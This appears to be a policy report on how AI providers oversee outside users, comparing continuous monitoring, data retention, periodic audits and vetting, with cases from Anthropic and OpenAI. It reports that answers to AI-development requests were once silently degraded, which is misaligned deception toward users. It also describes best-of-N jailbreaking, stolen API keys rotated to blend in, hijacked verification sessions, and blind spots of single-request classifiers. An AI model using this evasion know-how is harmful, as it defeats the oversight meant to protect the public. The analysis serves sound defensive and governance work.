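# Overseeing outside users of AI systems: continuous monitoring, periodic audits and light-touch review

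## Who the outside users are and what overseeing them means

AI developers give many outsiders access to their systems, including business customers, security specialists, independent testers, academics and government agencies. Overseeing these users means checking, while they have access, that they keep to the use they agreed to and that nobody else obtains their access. The provider, the company that runs the system and grants access, is responsible for this checking. The provider is usually the developer but sometimes a cloud company. Providers can do anything from automatically screening every request to almost nothing, and people who have thought about the question disagree on how much they should do.

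Suppose a firm that clients hire to break into their networks and find weak points asks OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, for a model that refuses fewer hacking-related requests. An ordinary model refuses to help with some of the firm's work. The wording of a request seldom shows whether it is innocent. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) points out that "find vulnerabilities in my code" may come from an engineer who wants to fix the code or from someone who wants to exploit it.

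OpenAI runs a programme called Daybreak for such firms. It may ask applicants about their security expertise and planned defensive work, and for evidence that they are trustworthy. Neither a contract nor a purchase guarantees approval. An approved firm can switch on "reduced refusals", a setting that makes the model decline fewer sensitive requests, though some safeguards stay in place. The firm may use the model only on systems that it owns or has explicit permission to test, and it may not pass its access on to its customers.

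After OpenAI approves a firm to use the model, it still has to decide how closely to watch that firm. It could run every request through automated checks and keep the text for weeks, ask to see the firm's records twice a year, or wait for a complaint. The firm has good reason to want nobody to read its requests, because they will describe its clients' unrepaired weaknesses. Daybreak approval does not guarantee that OpenAI will not store the requests, and the firm has to ask for that guarantee separately.

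### What different users need

Business customers care a good deal about confidentiality. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, consulted more than 100 of them about monitoring. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that many work under rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, and that they want their data in their own storage under their own encryption keys. Specialists, such as the security firm or a biologist who studies pathogens, need a system that will discuss dangerous subjects with them.

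Independent evaluators test models for dangerous capabilities, often before release. They need the safeguards turned off, information about how the developer built the model, and time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations; outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Academic researchers share some of these needs. They also need a model to stay available after its successor is released, because otherwise nobody can repeat their experiments.

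Governments are both testers and customers of AI systems. Britain's AI Security Institute and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models much as private evaluators do. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) mentions OpenAI's agreement with the United States to deploy models in classified environments, where a provider's ordinary reviewers presumably cannot read what users write.

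The party that signs the agreement is not always the person using the model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) distinguishes between the developer who trains a model, the deployer who serves it to others, the end user who sends the requests, and anyone who retrains the model or builds tools around it. When a bank puts a chatbot on its website, the provider has an agreement with the bank but not with the bank's customers. Daybreak avoids this problem by forbidding resale and customer-facing use. Elsewhere the provider has to rely on its customer to make sure end users follow the rules, and OpenAI makes customers who obtain reduced logging responsible for their own users' compliance.

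### Hosted models and downloadable weights

A provider can monitor only what passes through computers it has access to. If it hosts the model, every request reaches its servers, whether from a web page or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests. If a developer instead publishes the weights, the numerical parameters that training produces, anyone can copy them and run the model on their own hardware, where the developer cannot see what they do with it.

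Shevlane (2022) named the controlled arrangement in *Structured Access*. He compared it to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building, because the user can use the tool but doesn't get the information needed to rebuild it. He distinguished controls on use, which govern who may use the system and for what, from controls on modification and reproduction, which stop the user from removing the controls on use. Vetting was one of his controls on use. A developer that does not want its language model to diagnose patients could turn away applicants who plan to use it that way, without having to remove medicine from the training data.

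His main example was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. OpenAI sorted proposed uses into those it considered generally safe, such as extracting keywords, those it forbade, such as spam, and those it judged case by case, such as writing social media posts. It could enforce these rules because it could see how customers used the model and cut off those who broke them. Shevlane also described using a second model to filter a language model's output, which is now a standard safeguard. A developer that hands out local copies can still choose the recipients and issue licence keys that expire, but it has no direct way to monitor how they use the model, and it cannot take back information it has already given away.

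The same idea appears in current proposals. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes limiting the most capable systems to hosted interfaces or structured access agreements, with identity checks, logging and the power to revoke access, so that each use can be traced to an accountable party.

Some customers fall between the two cases, because they rent hardware in a data centre and run a model on it themselves. According to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026), reading the content of their work might require advances in confidential computing, which shields data from the machine's owner while still allowing limited checks. The cloud company could instead look for unusual amounts of computation, but misuse might not need enough to stand out. Ansari concludes that oversight through the big cloud companies leaves open-weight models ungoverned.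 This limits every regime described below, because users who object to being watched can move to an open-weight model if one is good enough for their purpose.

### How much of the model a user can see

Hosted access also varies in depth, and Charnock and colleagues divide it into three kinds. Black-box access lets a user send requests and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, and lets the user fine-tune the model (train it further on data the user chooses). White-box access gives a full view, including the activations (the values that pass through the network as it computes), the gradients (which show how a change in each parameter would alter the result) and the safety filters. Even with white-box access, the weights can stay on the developer's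 servers.

From these they build three access levels for evaluators, adding information about the model and time to test it:

- Access Level 1 (AL1) combines black-box access with minimal information. They think it may suit minor updates and models that pose little systemic risk.
- Access Level 2 (AL2) combines grey-box access with substantial information, for releases that bring a significant jump in capability.
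- Access Level 3 (AL3) combines white-box access with comprehensive information, for cases such as a step change in capability when the decision to release depends on the results. In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

Depth of access is a poor guide to how closely a provider should watch a user. What the system will do for the user matters more. AL1 already includes "helpful-only" models, which lack the training that teaches a model to refuse, and it lets the evaluator turn the safety filters off. Someone planning a cyberattack would gain more from that than from any quantity of gradients. The deeper levels mainly add a danger to the developer, whose design a user might reconstruct or leak. Plain queries carry some of that danger too. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) lists reverse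 engineering, extracting training data and training imitations among the things people can do through an API.

### Three ways of overseeing

A classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that scores requests or answers for signs of misuse. It can score a single exchange without storing it. Retention means keeping requests and answers for a set time so that people or programs can review them. Without it, nobody can look back over a user's conduct. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain prompts, responses and classifier results, for up to 30 days, or longer if the law or a need to prevent harm requires it. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a default minimum of 30 days for the company's most capable models.

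Zero data retention (ZDR) means that the provider stores no requests or answers after processing them, with narrow legal exceptions. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes one such exception. The law requires the company to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so it keeps images that it flags as such for manual review, whatever the customer's settings. A provider can still monitor traffic under ZDR. Anthropic, for example, temporarily lets eligible business customers use some of its covered models without retention, but still runs its real-time classifiers on all their traffic. Without stored records, the provider loses most of its ability to connect one exchange with another, unless it can arrange for automated checks on records that the customer holds.

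The clearest difference between the three regimes is timing. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight of AI systems, sorts interventions into real-time, scheduled and conditional ones, which follow an incident or some other trigger. Continuous monitoring, periodic audits and light-touch review correspond roughly to these three types, but they differ from one another in four other ways.

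| | Continuous monitoring | Periodic audit | Light-touch review |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the overseer sees | All use of the system | The user's records, controls and conduct, often by sample | Complaints and reports of incidents |
| When | As the use happens or soon after | At set or random intervals, or after a warning sign | Mainly after something has gone wrong |
| Who looks | Classifiers first, then people at the provider or the customer | The provider's reviewers or an outside auditor | The provider's staff, once someone alerts them |
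| What stays on file | Requests, answers and classifier scores, for a set time | The user's own records and the auditor's findings | No lasting record of content |
| What a finding leads to | A block, an investigation or a suspension | Corrections, narrower access or withdrawal | A warning or the end of access under the terms of use |

In continuous monitoring, people read what the classifiers flag, because hardly anyone could read everything. An audit can be only as good as the records the user has kept, so a dishonest user can undermine it by leaving things out or falsifying them. Actual arrangements often combine features of different approaches. For example, a customer with live classifiers and zero data retention is checked continuously but leaves hardly more on file than one under light-touch review.

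### Vetting, and audits of developers

Before granting access, the provider vets users by checking who they are, what the access is for and whether they are accountable to anyone. Oversight takes place while users have access, whether through continuous monitoring, periodic audits or light-touch review.

The usual model for vetting comes from banking, where it is called "know your customer". As Egan and Heim (2023) recount in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, the US Bank Secrecy Act, as amended by the USA PATRIOT Act, requires banks to identify their customers and the real owners of corporate customers, assess risks, and look harder at riskier customers. These rules, which AI companies cite as a precedent for checking identity, also require banks to keep monitoring their customers and to report suspicious activity to the government.

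From 1972 to 1985 regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports, but also to more evasion by customers. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so people split their money across days and accounts to stay below the limit. This practice, known as "structuring", later became a crime. In 1989 the Group of Seven governments set up the Financial Action Task Force, which promotes common international standards.

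Egan and Heim wanted similar checks on customers who rent very large amounts of computing power. The provider would track how much each customer used, without having to read any content. Ansari considers how such checks might apply to everyday use of models, where customers send many small requests, a lot of them written by software. A bank's identity checks look fairly easy to copy, but its ongoing monitoring of accounts is much harder, because a payment has an amount and a recipient, while a request to a model may need interpreting.

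"Audit" is ambiguous because in AI policy it often refers to an examination of the developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the word to mean that independent third parties with deep access to non-public information rigorously verify developers' claims about safety and security. It also recommends periodic, event-triggered and continuous checks, but these are checks of the company. In a periodic audit of a user, the developer examines the user. An evaluator auditing OpenAI has to use OpenAI's model, so during the audit it is also an outside user whose activity OpenAI may wish to monitor.

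### Trust and security risk

Trust here means the provider's evidence-based estimate of how likely a user is to stay within the agreed use and keep the access secure. A well-meaning user can still fail to keep it secure. Anthropic reports attempts at misuse that involved credentials stolen from business customers, who presumably had no part in the misuse. OpenAI requires individuals in its trusted-access programme to have a hardware security key, a small physical device that protects the login.

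Security risk is the harm that could follow if the access were misused, stolen or handled carelessly, weighted by the chance that harm would follow once one of those things had happened. That chance depends, for example, on whether a thief could do anything serious with the model and what other obstacles would remain. It excludes the chance that this particular user will misbehave or lose a password, because including that would make trust part of risk instead of a separate quantity. OpenAI's criteria for Daybreak likewise list the verification of identity and trust separately from considerations of risk.

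Trust and risk can both be high. Suppose a government institute is testing the helpful-only version of an unreleased model with the classifiers off. Few users could earn more trust, because the provider knows the institute and its staff, the staff answer to a public body, and the purpose of the work is plain. Yet the model will attempt almost anything the staff ask, and would do the same for anyone who stole a login. Trust and risk are both low for an anonymous student who uses an ordinary chatbot to summarise essays, since the provider has almost no evidence about the student but also almost nothing to fear. A provider that considered only trust would monitor the student and leave the institute alone, while one that considered only risk would do the reverse.

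## The case for continuous monitoring

Supporters of continuous monitoring would monitor both the student and the institute. They accept that some users deserve more trust than others, but they doubt that a provider can rely on that trust for long. The provider's information about a customer dates from some time ago, and it cannot be sure who is using the account today.

Anthropic argues for continuous monitoring on roughly three grounds. Some misuse becomes visible only when many requests are viewed together, so the provider has to keep requests for a while. Attackers can do serious damage within hours, so the provider has to monitor use as it happens. Thieves also take over approved customers' accounts, so the provider has to monitor those customers too. A person can accept some of these premises without the others. For example, someone who worries only about speed has a reason to want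 live classifiers but no reason to want stored records.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a plan from Google DeepMind (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), defines monitoring as detecting when someone is trying to access dangerous capabilities and responding in a way that stops them from causing severe harm. By that definition, a provider's monitoring has failed if it discovers an attack a month after the attack succeeded, even though the records it kept are useful.

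### Misuse spread over many requests

In single-request detection, a classifier scores one exchange at a time, whereas in cross-request detection the provider compares stored requests from different times, and sometimes from different accounts. A single request can contain a whole conversation, because chat software normally sends the earlier messages along with each new one. The classifier can therefore take that conversation into account, but not a second one that the same user opens an hour later.

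In *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Axios recounts an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. A user asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation, and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. Any network administrator might ask either question, but together they could be preparation for a break-in.

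A made-up example illustrates how much an account's history can add. Suppose that attackers control 1 account in 10,000 and ask a certain sort of question twice as often as other users do. One such question raises the chance that an account belongs to an attacker from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 5,000, which is too low to justify any action. If each further question were equally strong evidence, ten in all would raise the chance to about 9%, and fourteen to about 62%. Real requests are weaker evidence than this, because questions about one job tend to come together whoever asks them. A security firm testing its clients' networks will ask about weaknesses, remote access and detection tools in much the same order as a criminal would. A provider can learn from an account's history that it is unusual, but may still need to know something about the customer to tell whether the account is dangerous.

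Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes two kinds of misuse that checks on single requests can miss. One is "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will get through. The other is the long campaign, such as state espionage or data theft for extortion. Long campaigns are the stronger reason to retain requests. A provider could notice many best-of-N attacks by counting how often each account set off the classifier, without storing what the user wrote. But that count would not reveal a campaign in which every request scores low, so the provider would need the requests themselves to detect it.

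In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic describes such campaigns among the operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, Chinese-speaking operators targeted roughly fifty organisations. A lead AI agent divided the work among many parallel subagents, and the operators saved target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions between sessions. Much of what a subagent sent to the model was presumably a small technical job that showed little of the overall purpose. In another campaign, a French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 invented news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Rewriting a news story is an ordinary request, and nobody would notice from one article that the agency was having the same story rewritten in opposite political directions for different audiences.

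These cases show that misuse can be spread out, but not that checks on single requests would have missed it. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 gives more direct support. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, the company has seen attackers use a compromised account or key against the customer who owned it, and it caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time. "Several" is vague, and the claim comes from a company defending its own policy. Still, OpenAI, a competitor that disagrees with Anthropic about storage, accepts that a provider needs some context over time.

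### Fast attacks and stolen accounts

The case for continuous monitoring rests on how quickly attackers now work. One intrusion that Anthropic investigated went from a single stolen developer token, a credential for a programmer's tools, to full administrative control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours. In another, attackers copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. An auditor who checks every six months will learn about such an attack long after the data was stolen.

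Speed also makes cross-request detection harder, since a pattern takes time to form and a three-hour breach may be over before one does. But a provider can often prevent the rest of the campaign. One Russian-speaking group found a method that worked on an AI company and then tried it on about thirty others in roughly four days. A provider that noticed on the first day could have prevented most of those attempts, even if it was too late for the first victim.

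The reason to monitor customers who have passed every check is that their accounts can be stolen. A business's software identifies itself to the provider with an API key, a string of characters that works for anyone who has it. Criminals connected with ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment not to publish it, used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking political hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, rotating among them so that his requests blended with those of the rightful owners. Vetting the owners more carefully would have made no difference. If anything, a thief would prefer a highly trusted customer's key, because the provider expects less trouble from that customer and may have relaxed the safeguards on the account.

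Thieves can also attack the vetting. The group that targeted AI companies set up fake identity-check pages that relayed a victim's answers to the real service. Once the victim had completed the real check, the group took over the verified session.

People with legitimate access may also go beyond it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models. The contractors had been given access for a purpose, but that gave Anthropic little basis for predicting what they would do once they had it.

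All of this counts against relying on vetting alone. It is weaker evidence that monitoring will catch what vetting misses, since the thieves used a provider's service for weeks even though the provider already monitored its customers, and Anthropic learned about the contractors from an outside tip.

### From a request to a ban

Suppose a thief has the security firm's API key and starts sending requests. A classifier scores each request, and the provider may also score the answer before releasing it. Shah and colleagues mention using the model's internal activations as another option. The provider chooses the score at which it steps in.

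It can then refuse, or pass the request to a less capable model that would be less help in doing harm. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic does one or the other with some requests about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and tells the user. With requests about building highly capable AI, it at first made the answers worse without telling anyone, but changed course after researchers protested. A notice helps honest users, who can rephrase the question or apply for fuller access, but it also helps attackers learn which requests trigger these measures.

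Everything described so far works in real time and needs no stored data, and for some material that is enough. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American body that receives reports of child abuse images. It made 12,614 of them because an uploaded file matched the digital fingerprint of a known image, which can be checked without any history.

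Now suppose the thief is careful and never scores high enough to be blocked. The provider then has to link the thief's requests to one another, which requires stored data. Requests with the same key are easy to link, but linking one person's requests is harder when a customer, such as the bank in the earlier example, serves thousands of people through one key, because they all look like one user. Anthropic's *API safeguards tools* invites such customers to send a scrambled identifier for each end user, so that Anthropic can tell when two requests came from the same person without learning who it is. Sending these identifiers is optional, so a provider may know which customer a suspicious request came through but not which of its users wrote it.

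The linked record soon becomes too long for people to read, so software analyses it first. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues describe in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* how Anthropic did this after October 2024, when it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. A model summarises individual interactions and then summarises the summaries, so a reviewer can see an account's overall activity. They presented the method as early research. By May 2025 Anthropic was listing "offline monitoring", which examines traffic afterwards, separately from the "real-time classifier guards" that can stop an answer.

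People review the cases that remain after automated filtering. Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use of its models gives an idea of the scale. ai.rud.is reports that a second round of automated filtering in that system removes false alarms and leaves about 50 cases a week for researchers to read. A reviewer looking at the security firm's account might find that requests had begun to arrive at odd hours and concerned companies that were not the firm's clients. To know that the companies were not clients, the reviewer would have to ask the firm or have its client list on file.

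The provider can then warn the user, suspend the account or close it, and it may inform the victims or the authorities. Closing an account takes effect at once, even if the provider needed weeks of records to find grounds for it. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. These bans enforce all of its policies, including its rules about which countries may use Claude, so the total doesn't measure dangerous misuse. In the same period, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, about one for every ten appeals.

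An investigation can also improve the live checks. After closing the account of a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, Anthropic built automated detectors based on the operation's patterns of use to identify and block similar operations. Such a detector may need only a handful of requests to spot a pattern that investigators needed months of records to find. A provider that stores no records can still use these detectors, but it has to get them from someone who does.

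### Anthropic's rule for its most capable models

In June 2026 Anthropic turned this reasoning into a rule. It designates some of its systems as Covered Models, meaning that their abilities, for example in software engineering or cybersecurity, are a substantial step up from earlier ones and would make misuse more dangerous. Anthropic had designated six by November 2026:

| Models | Designated | Who can use them |
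|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | Fable: general release; Mythos: approved partners |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 | 31 August 2026 | Fable: general release; Mythos: approved partners |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | Fable: general release; Mythos: approved partners |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, as are the two 5.1 versions, but Fable has extra safeguards, particularly in cybersecurity and biology. The rule covers both Fable and Mythos. Partners must pass vetting to get Mythos, but the argument about stolen accounts still applies to them, and Anthropic keeps records of their use by default.

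After the 30-day minimum, Anthropic automatically deletes the stored prompts and answers unless they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them. The rule also applies to customers who buy Fable through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. On Amazon's and Google's own services, the stored data stays in that company's cloud. Users of Anthropic's consumer plans noticed no change, because the company already kept their conversations. Organisations with zero data retention, however, had to accept storage for these models or keep to older ones.

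Automated systems review the stored data by default. According to Anthropic, its staff ordinarily cannot read the data, and a small group of approved reviewers can gain access only through a controlled route, "for example" when the automated systems have flagged something as potentially harmful. A tamper-proof log records every access, and the reviewers cannot suppress it. Some organisations can also obtain logs of access to their own data and hold the encryption keys. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* reported at the launch that Anthropic had promised not to train new models on the stored data. These conditions are fairly strict, though the words "for example" leave open what else might justify access.

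By early April 2026 Anthropic had completed an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. In its August risk report, which Axios quotes, the company predicted that customers would dislike the retention rule and that the rule might lose it business, but called retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests". This stated reason is more credible because companies seldom invent reasons for policies they expect to lose money on. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the records, because they can help it notice competitors who collect its models' answers to train their own, a practice called distillation. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic counts such an attack as successful only if it gathers roughly 10,000 transcripts or more, so this misuse also shows up across many requests.

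The evidence for the rule is weaker than the reasoning. In the cases Anthropic published, attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the only case involving the Fable or Mythos class was one of distillation. The lack of other cases proves little, because Fable had been out for less than three months when the period covered ended, and its extra safeguards may have deterred attackers. Still, Anthropic required retention for the models where it had seen hardly any misuse, and let eligible customers go without it on older models of the kind attackers were using. Anthropic can reply that one successful attack with a stronger model could do far more harm, which makes the rule a reasonable precaution, though one based on a forecast about Fable and Mythos.

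The temporary exception that lets eligible business customers avoid retention is harder to reconcile with the argument. Anthropic limits the exception to the Fable models and customers' own internal applications, can withdraw it if it finds misuse, and intends to end it once a system that leaves the records with the customer is ready. These customers are presumably careful and well known to the company, but they are also the kind whose keys a thief would most want. While the exception lasts, Anthropic lacks the retained records it called essential for noticing such a theft.

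Thirty days of storage is a compromise. It is long enough to reveal most of a month-long campaign, but a patient attacker could spread the work over a year. Longer storage has sometimes been useful. From May 2025 to April 2026, a fault let Anthropic's human-feedback contractors use its models without the classifiers that block dangerous biology, and also stopped the system from recording what those classifiers would have flagged. According to ai.rud.is, the company used a newer model to check the transcripts it still had and found no evidence of worrying misuse. If it had deleted everything after 30 days, it could have checked only the last month.

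### Whether monitoring treats everyone as a suspect

Someone could accept that continuous monitoring works and still object that it searches the words of millions of people because a few of them may be dangerous. Police are ordinarily supposed to have some reason to suspect a person before searching that person's papers, but continuous monitoring searches everyone without prior suspicion. The objection applies even if no human reads the words, because a lawyer or journalist who knows that a record exists may hesitate to write certain things down, and the provider can later decide to look for something it doesn't look for today.

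Anthropic's conditions for human access answer most of the objection to monitoring everyone. If software reads what users write and people see only what it flags, monitoring exposes very little to anyone. Monitoring everyone also avoids singling anyone out as a suspect, as with metal detectors at airports. A provider that watched only suspicious customers would first have to decide who looked suspicious, which invites prejudice, and it would miss an account stolen from a respectable bank.

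This is a good answer to the fear that strangers will read everyone's messages. It does less for people whose honest work resembles misuse. The classifiers will seldom flag a student's essay, but every week they may flag a penetration tester or a biologist who studies pathogens, so human reviewers will see much more of these users' work than of anyone else's. That work is often the most confidential, too. Mistakes can also harm users when no person has read their messages, as happened to the owners of 42,000 wrongly closed accounts.

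Automation also doesn't remove the record. In *The New York Times*'s copyright suit against OpenAI, a court ordered the company to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including some that users had erased. A provider's promise about who may read stored data doesn't prevent a court from ordering its disclosure or a thief from stealing it. The only complete protection is not to store the data, and providers offer that mainly to large organisations. A student who summarises essays on one of Anthropic's consumer plans poses very little risk but has no zero-retention option.

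## The case for vetting users and auditing them periodically

Under periodic audits, a provider has less need to store a customer's requests, because the customer keeps its own records and knows that somebody may inspect them. This suits institutions such as universities, security firms and government laboratories better than a student using an ordinary chatbot. The provider would vet each institution thoroughly, agree with it on what the access is for, and then mostly leave it alone.

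Accountable institutions have a lot to lose. A security firm depends on its clients' confidence, and a university on its grants and reputation. Suppose a firm could make $10,000 by misusing its access, but would lose $1 million of business if anyone found out. If the chance of discovery is above 1%, the firm would lose money on average, so occasional audits may be enough to deter it. This reasoning does not apply to a criminal with a stolen key, who has no business to lose. A dishonest employee could also keep the $10,000 while the employer lost the clients, so the argument only works if the employer supervises its staff.

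Audits also expose less confidential material. An auditor who reads a hundred of the firm's requests in its office learns about a few clients' weaknesses, whereas a provider that stores every request for 30 days holds information about all the clients. Honest users may also lose less time. A penetration tester whose work keeps triggering a classifier faces interruptions all year, but an audit ends after a few days or weeks. Audits may not save money, because auditors need wages and software can score a request very cheaply.

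The remaining argument is that some work is too specialised for software to judge. The head of the laboratory knows whether an experiment makes sense, even when a classifier cannot determine it.

### Vouching for scientists

Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) make this argument for biology in *Know Your Scientist*. They think content filters fail for tools that predict the shape of proteins or design new ones, such as AlphaFold and RFdiffusion. A user can get round a keyword filter by choosing other words. A homology search, which compares a new sequence with those of known pathogens, misses a dangerous design that resembles none of them. Scientists' catalogues of what proteins do are incomplete, and no current method reliably predicts from a sequence whether the result would be toxic or cause disease. Since providers often cannot tell whether an output is dangerous, Feldman and colleagues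 want them to consider whether they trust the person requesting it.

Under the proposal, a researcher applies for access through a university, company or other research institution, which confirms the researcher's identity and vouches for the planned work. The provider keeps a list of institutions it trusts to do this, and can require more of them when the tool is more dangerous. It refuses access to anyone on certain government lists, such as those of sanctioned people and terrorist organisations, and to anyone convicted under biological weapons laws. An independent researcher can ask an institution to sponsor them, and the sponsor's standing suffers if it chooses badly.

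Once the researcher has access, software screens the tool's outputs as they appear. The provider may freeze a suspicious result while a person compares it with the researcher's declared purpose. Someone developing a flu vaccine has good reason to generate sequences that resemble viral proteins, but someone who claimed to be studying mitochondrial genomes does not. The provider also adds up each researcher's warning signs over time, such as repeated flagged outputs. A person must review the case before the provider suspends anyone. Providers would share a list of users who had lost access, so that those users could not move to another tool.

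The proposal therefore combines vetting with continuous monitoring, although Feldman and colleagues describe it as a shift from inspecting content to verifying users. They think providers need both, because monitoring is needed to detect gradual misuse and identity checks to show who was responsible. They leave the timetable for reviews to each provider. Neither their paper nor the banking rules they take as their model supports replacing monitoring with vetting and a yearly audit.

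*Know Your Scientist* relies partly on homology searches for its screening, although it considers them inadequate. It argues that an imperfect signal is still useful when a reviewer knows what the researcher is supposed to be doing. That knowledge works well for clearing up false alarms like the vaccine developer's, but it doesn't help with a dangerous design that never raises an alarm. The argument is also strongest for tools that work with protein sequences. Someone who wants a chatbot's help with a pathogen usually has to ask in words, which a classifier has a better chance of interpreting correctly.

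If an institution such as a university repeatedly vouches for people who misuse a tool, all its researchers could lose access. This gives the institution a reason to choose carefully, but also a reason to keep quiet if it discovers misuse. An audit by someone else reduces this problem because the institution no longer decides alone what the provider learns.

### An audit from start to finish

An audit of the security firm in the earlier example could work like the American government's inspections of laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens or toxins. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates these "select agents". The agents include the organisms that cause anthrax and smallpox, and toxins such as ricin.

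The audit begins with an agreement that the firm signs before it gets access. The agreement states the approved purpose, which staff may use the model, which records the firm must keep and what an auditor may see. It must also include the firm's consent to inspections, since a firm with something to hide would refuse them later.

The firm then logs its requests and the model's answers. It records who sent each request and for which job, and keeps the client's written permission to test the system concerned. These records are useful only if an auditor can trust them. The 2006 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations required laboratories to keep their records for three years, restrict access to them and make sure others could verify their authenticity.

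An AI provider has an advantage over a laboratory inspector because it can count a customer's requests without reading them, much as Egan and Heim propose that cloud companies track computing power. If the provider billed the customer for 10,000 requests and the customer's log contains 9,000, the auditor knows that requests are missing, even if the provider stored none of the text. The count would not reveal that the customer had rewritten a request in its log. To detect that, the provider could keep a digital fingerprint of each request, a short code that no longer matches if anyone changes the text.

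Next, the auditor compares a sample of requests with the approved purpose. The auditor has to choose the sample, because the firm would naturally offer its most innocent work. If 1% of the requests were improper, a random sample of 100 would have a 63% chance of including at least one. If only 1 in 10,000 were improper, the chance would fall to about 1%. Random sampling is therefore good at finding repeated misuse but likely to miss a single serious act, so the auditor should also pick out requests that look odd, such as those concerning a company that never gave permission for a test.

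The auditor also checks who can use the account by comparing the list of approved staff with the active logins and API keys, and by looking for keys that still work after their owners have left. In laboratories, people with access to select agents may not share their keycards or passwords and must report a lost one immediately, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations.

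Interviews can reveal things the log leaves out. The auditor might ask several testers separately how they used the model during one job, then check whether their accounts agree with each other and with the log. A tester may also mention that colleagues find the approved login inconvenient and borrow each other's.

Finally, the auditor reports what is wrong and how serious it is. The Federal Select Agent Program aims to send a laboratory its final report within 30 business days, and to give notice within 10 of any violation that needs urgent action. The laboratory usually has 30 days to fix the problems. If its failings are more systemic, it can agree to a longer corrective plan and, according to the program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions*, submit progress reports. The government can suspend the whole laboratory, or only its work with one pathogen, the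 activities of one lead scientist or the use of one area. An AI provider could likewise restore normal refusals for one team and let the rest of the firm keep working.

### How often to audit, and who should do it

Scheduled audits are the easiest to organise, but they give a careless firm time to tidy up and a dishonest one time to alter its records. Random audits deter misuse better because the firm cannot predict them, though they disrupt work more. Triggered audits follow a warning sign, such as a complaint or a stolen password, so they concentrate effort where there is reason to suspect a problem. But a provider that does not monitor its users will notice few of these signs.

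The Federal Select Agent Program uses all of these. For an announced inspection, it may contact the laboratory up to six months ahead to suggest dates, and the lead inspector starts arranging documents and interviews one or two months before the visit. For an unannounced one, the laboratory is told the day before or the same day. The program's *Inspection Checklist for Inspections* requires laboratories to admit inspectors without prior notice and let them copy any related records. Certain events also trigger a count of the pathogens in long-term storage, including a theft, the relocation of a collection, and the arrival or departure of a lead scientist. An AI provider could likewise audit the firm when its management changes or when it moves to a more capable model.

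More frequent audits find problems sooner but take more time. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, examine this trade-off for audits of AI developers, and much of what they say also applies to users. Across industries, internal auditors typically review high-risk areas once a year, moderate-risk areas every 12 to 24 months and low-risk areas every 24 to 36 months. Few organisations audit anything quarterly, because a formal audit often takes several weeks and pulls staff from their ordinary work to answer questions and find documents. Too many audits produce "assurance fatigue". Gomez and colleagues would reserve quarterly or twice-yearly audits for the highest-risk areas and the period after a serious incident. They also recommend quick, limited reviews of six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens.

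A yearly interval may be too long for AI. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days, so about three would fall between yearly audits. They also note that misuse changed quickly in 2025. In August, Anthropic reported that people were still closely directing the cyberattacks carried out with its model, but by November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work. A firm that passed an audit in August would have shown only that its controls were adequate for the earlier kind of attack. Automated auditing in near real time would solve this problem, but if it covered every request, it would be a form of continuous monitoring.

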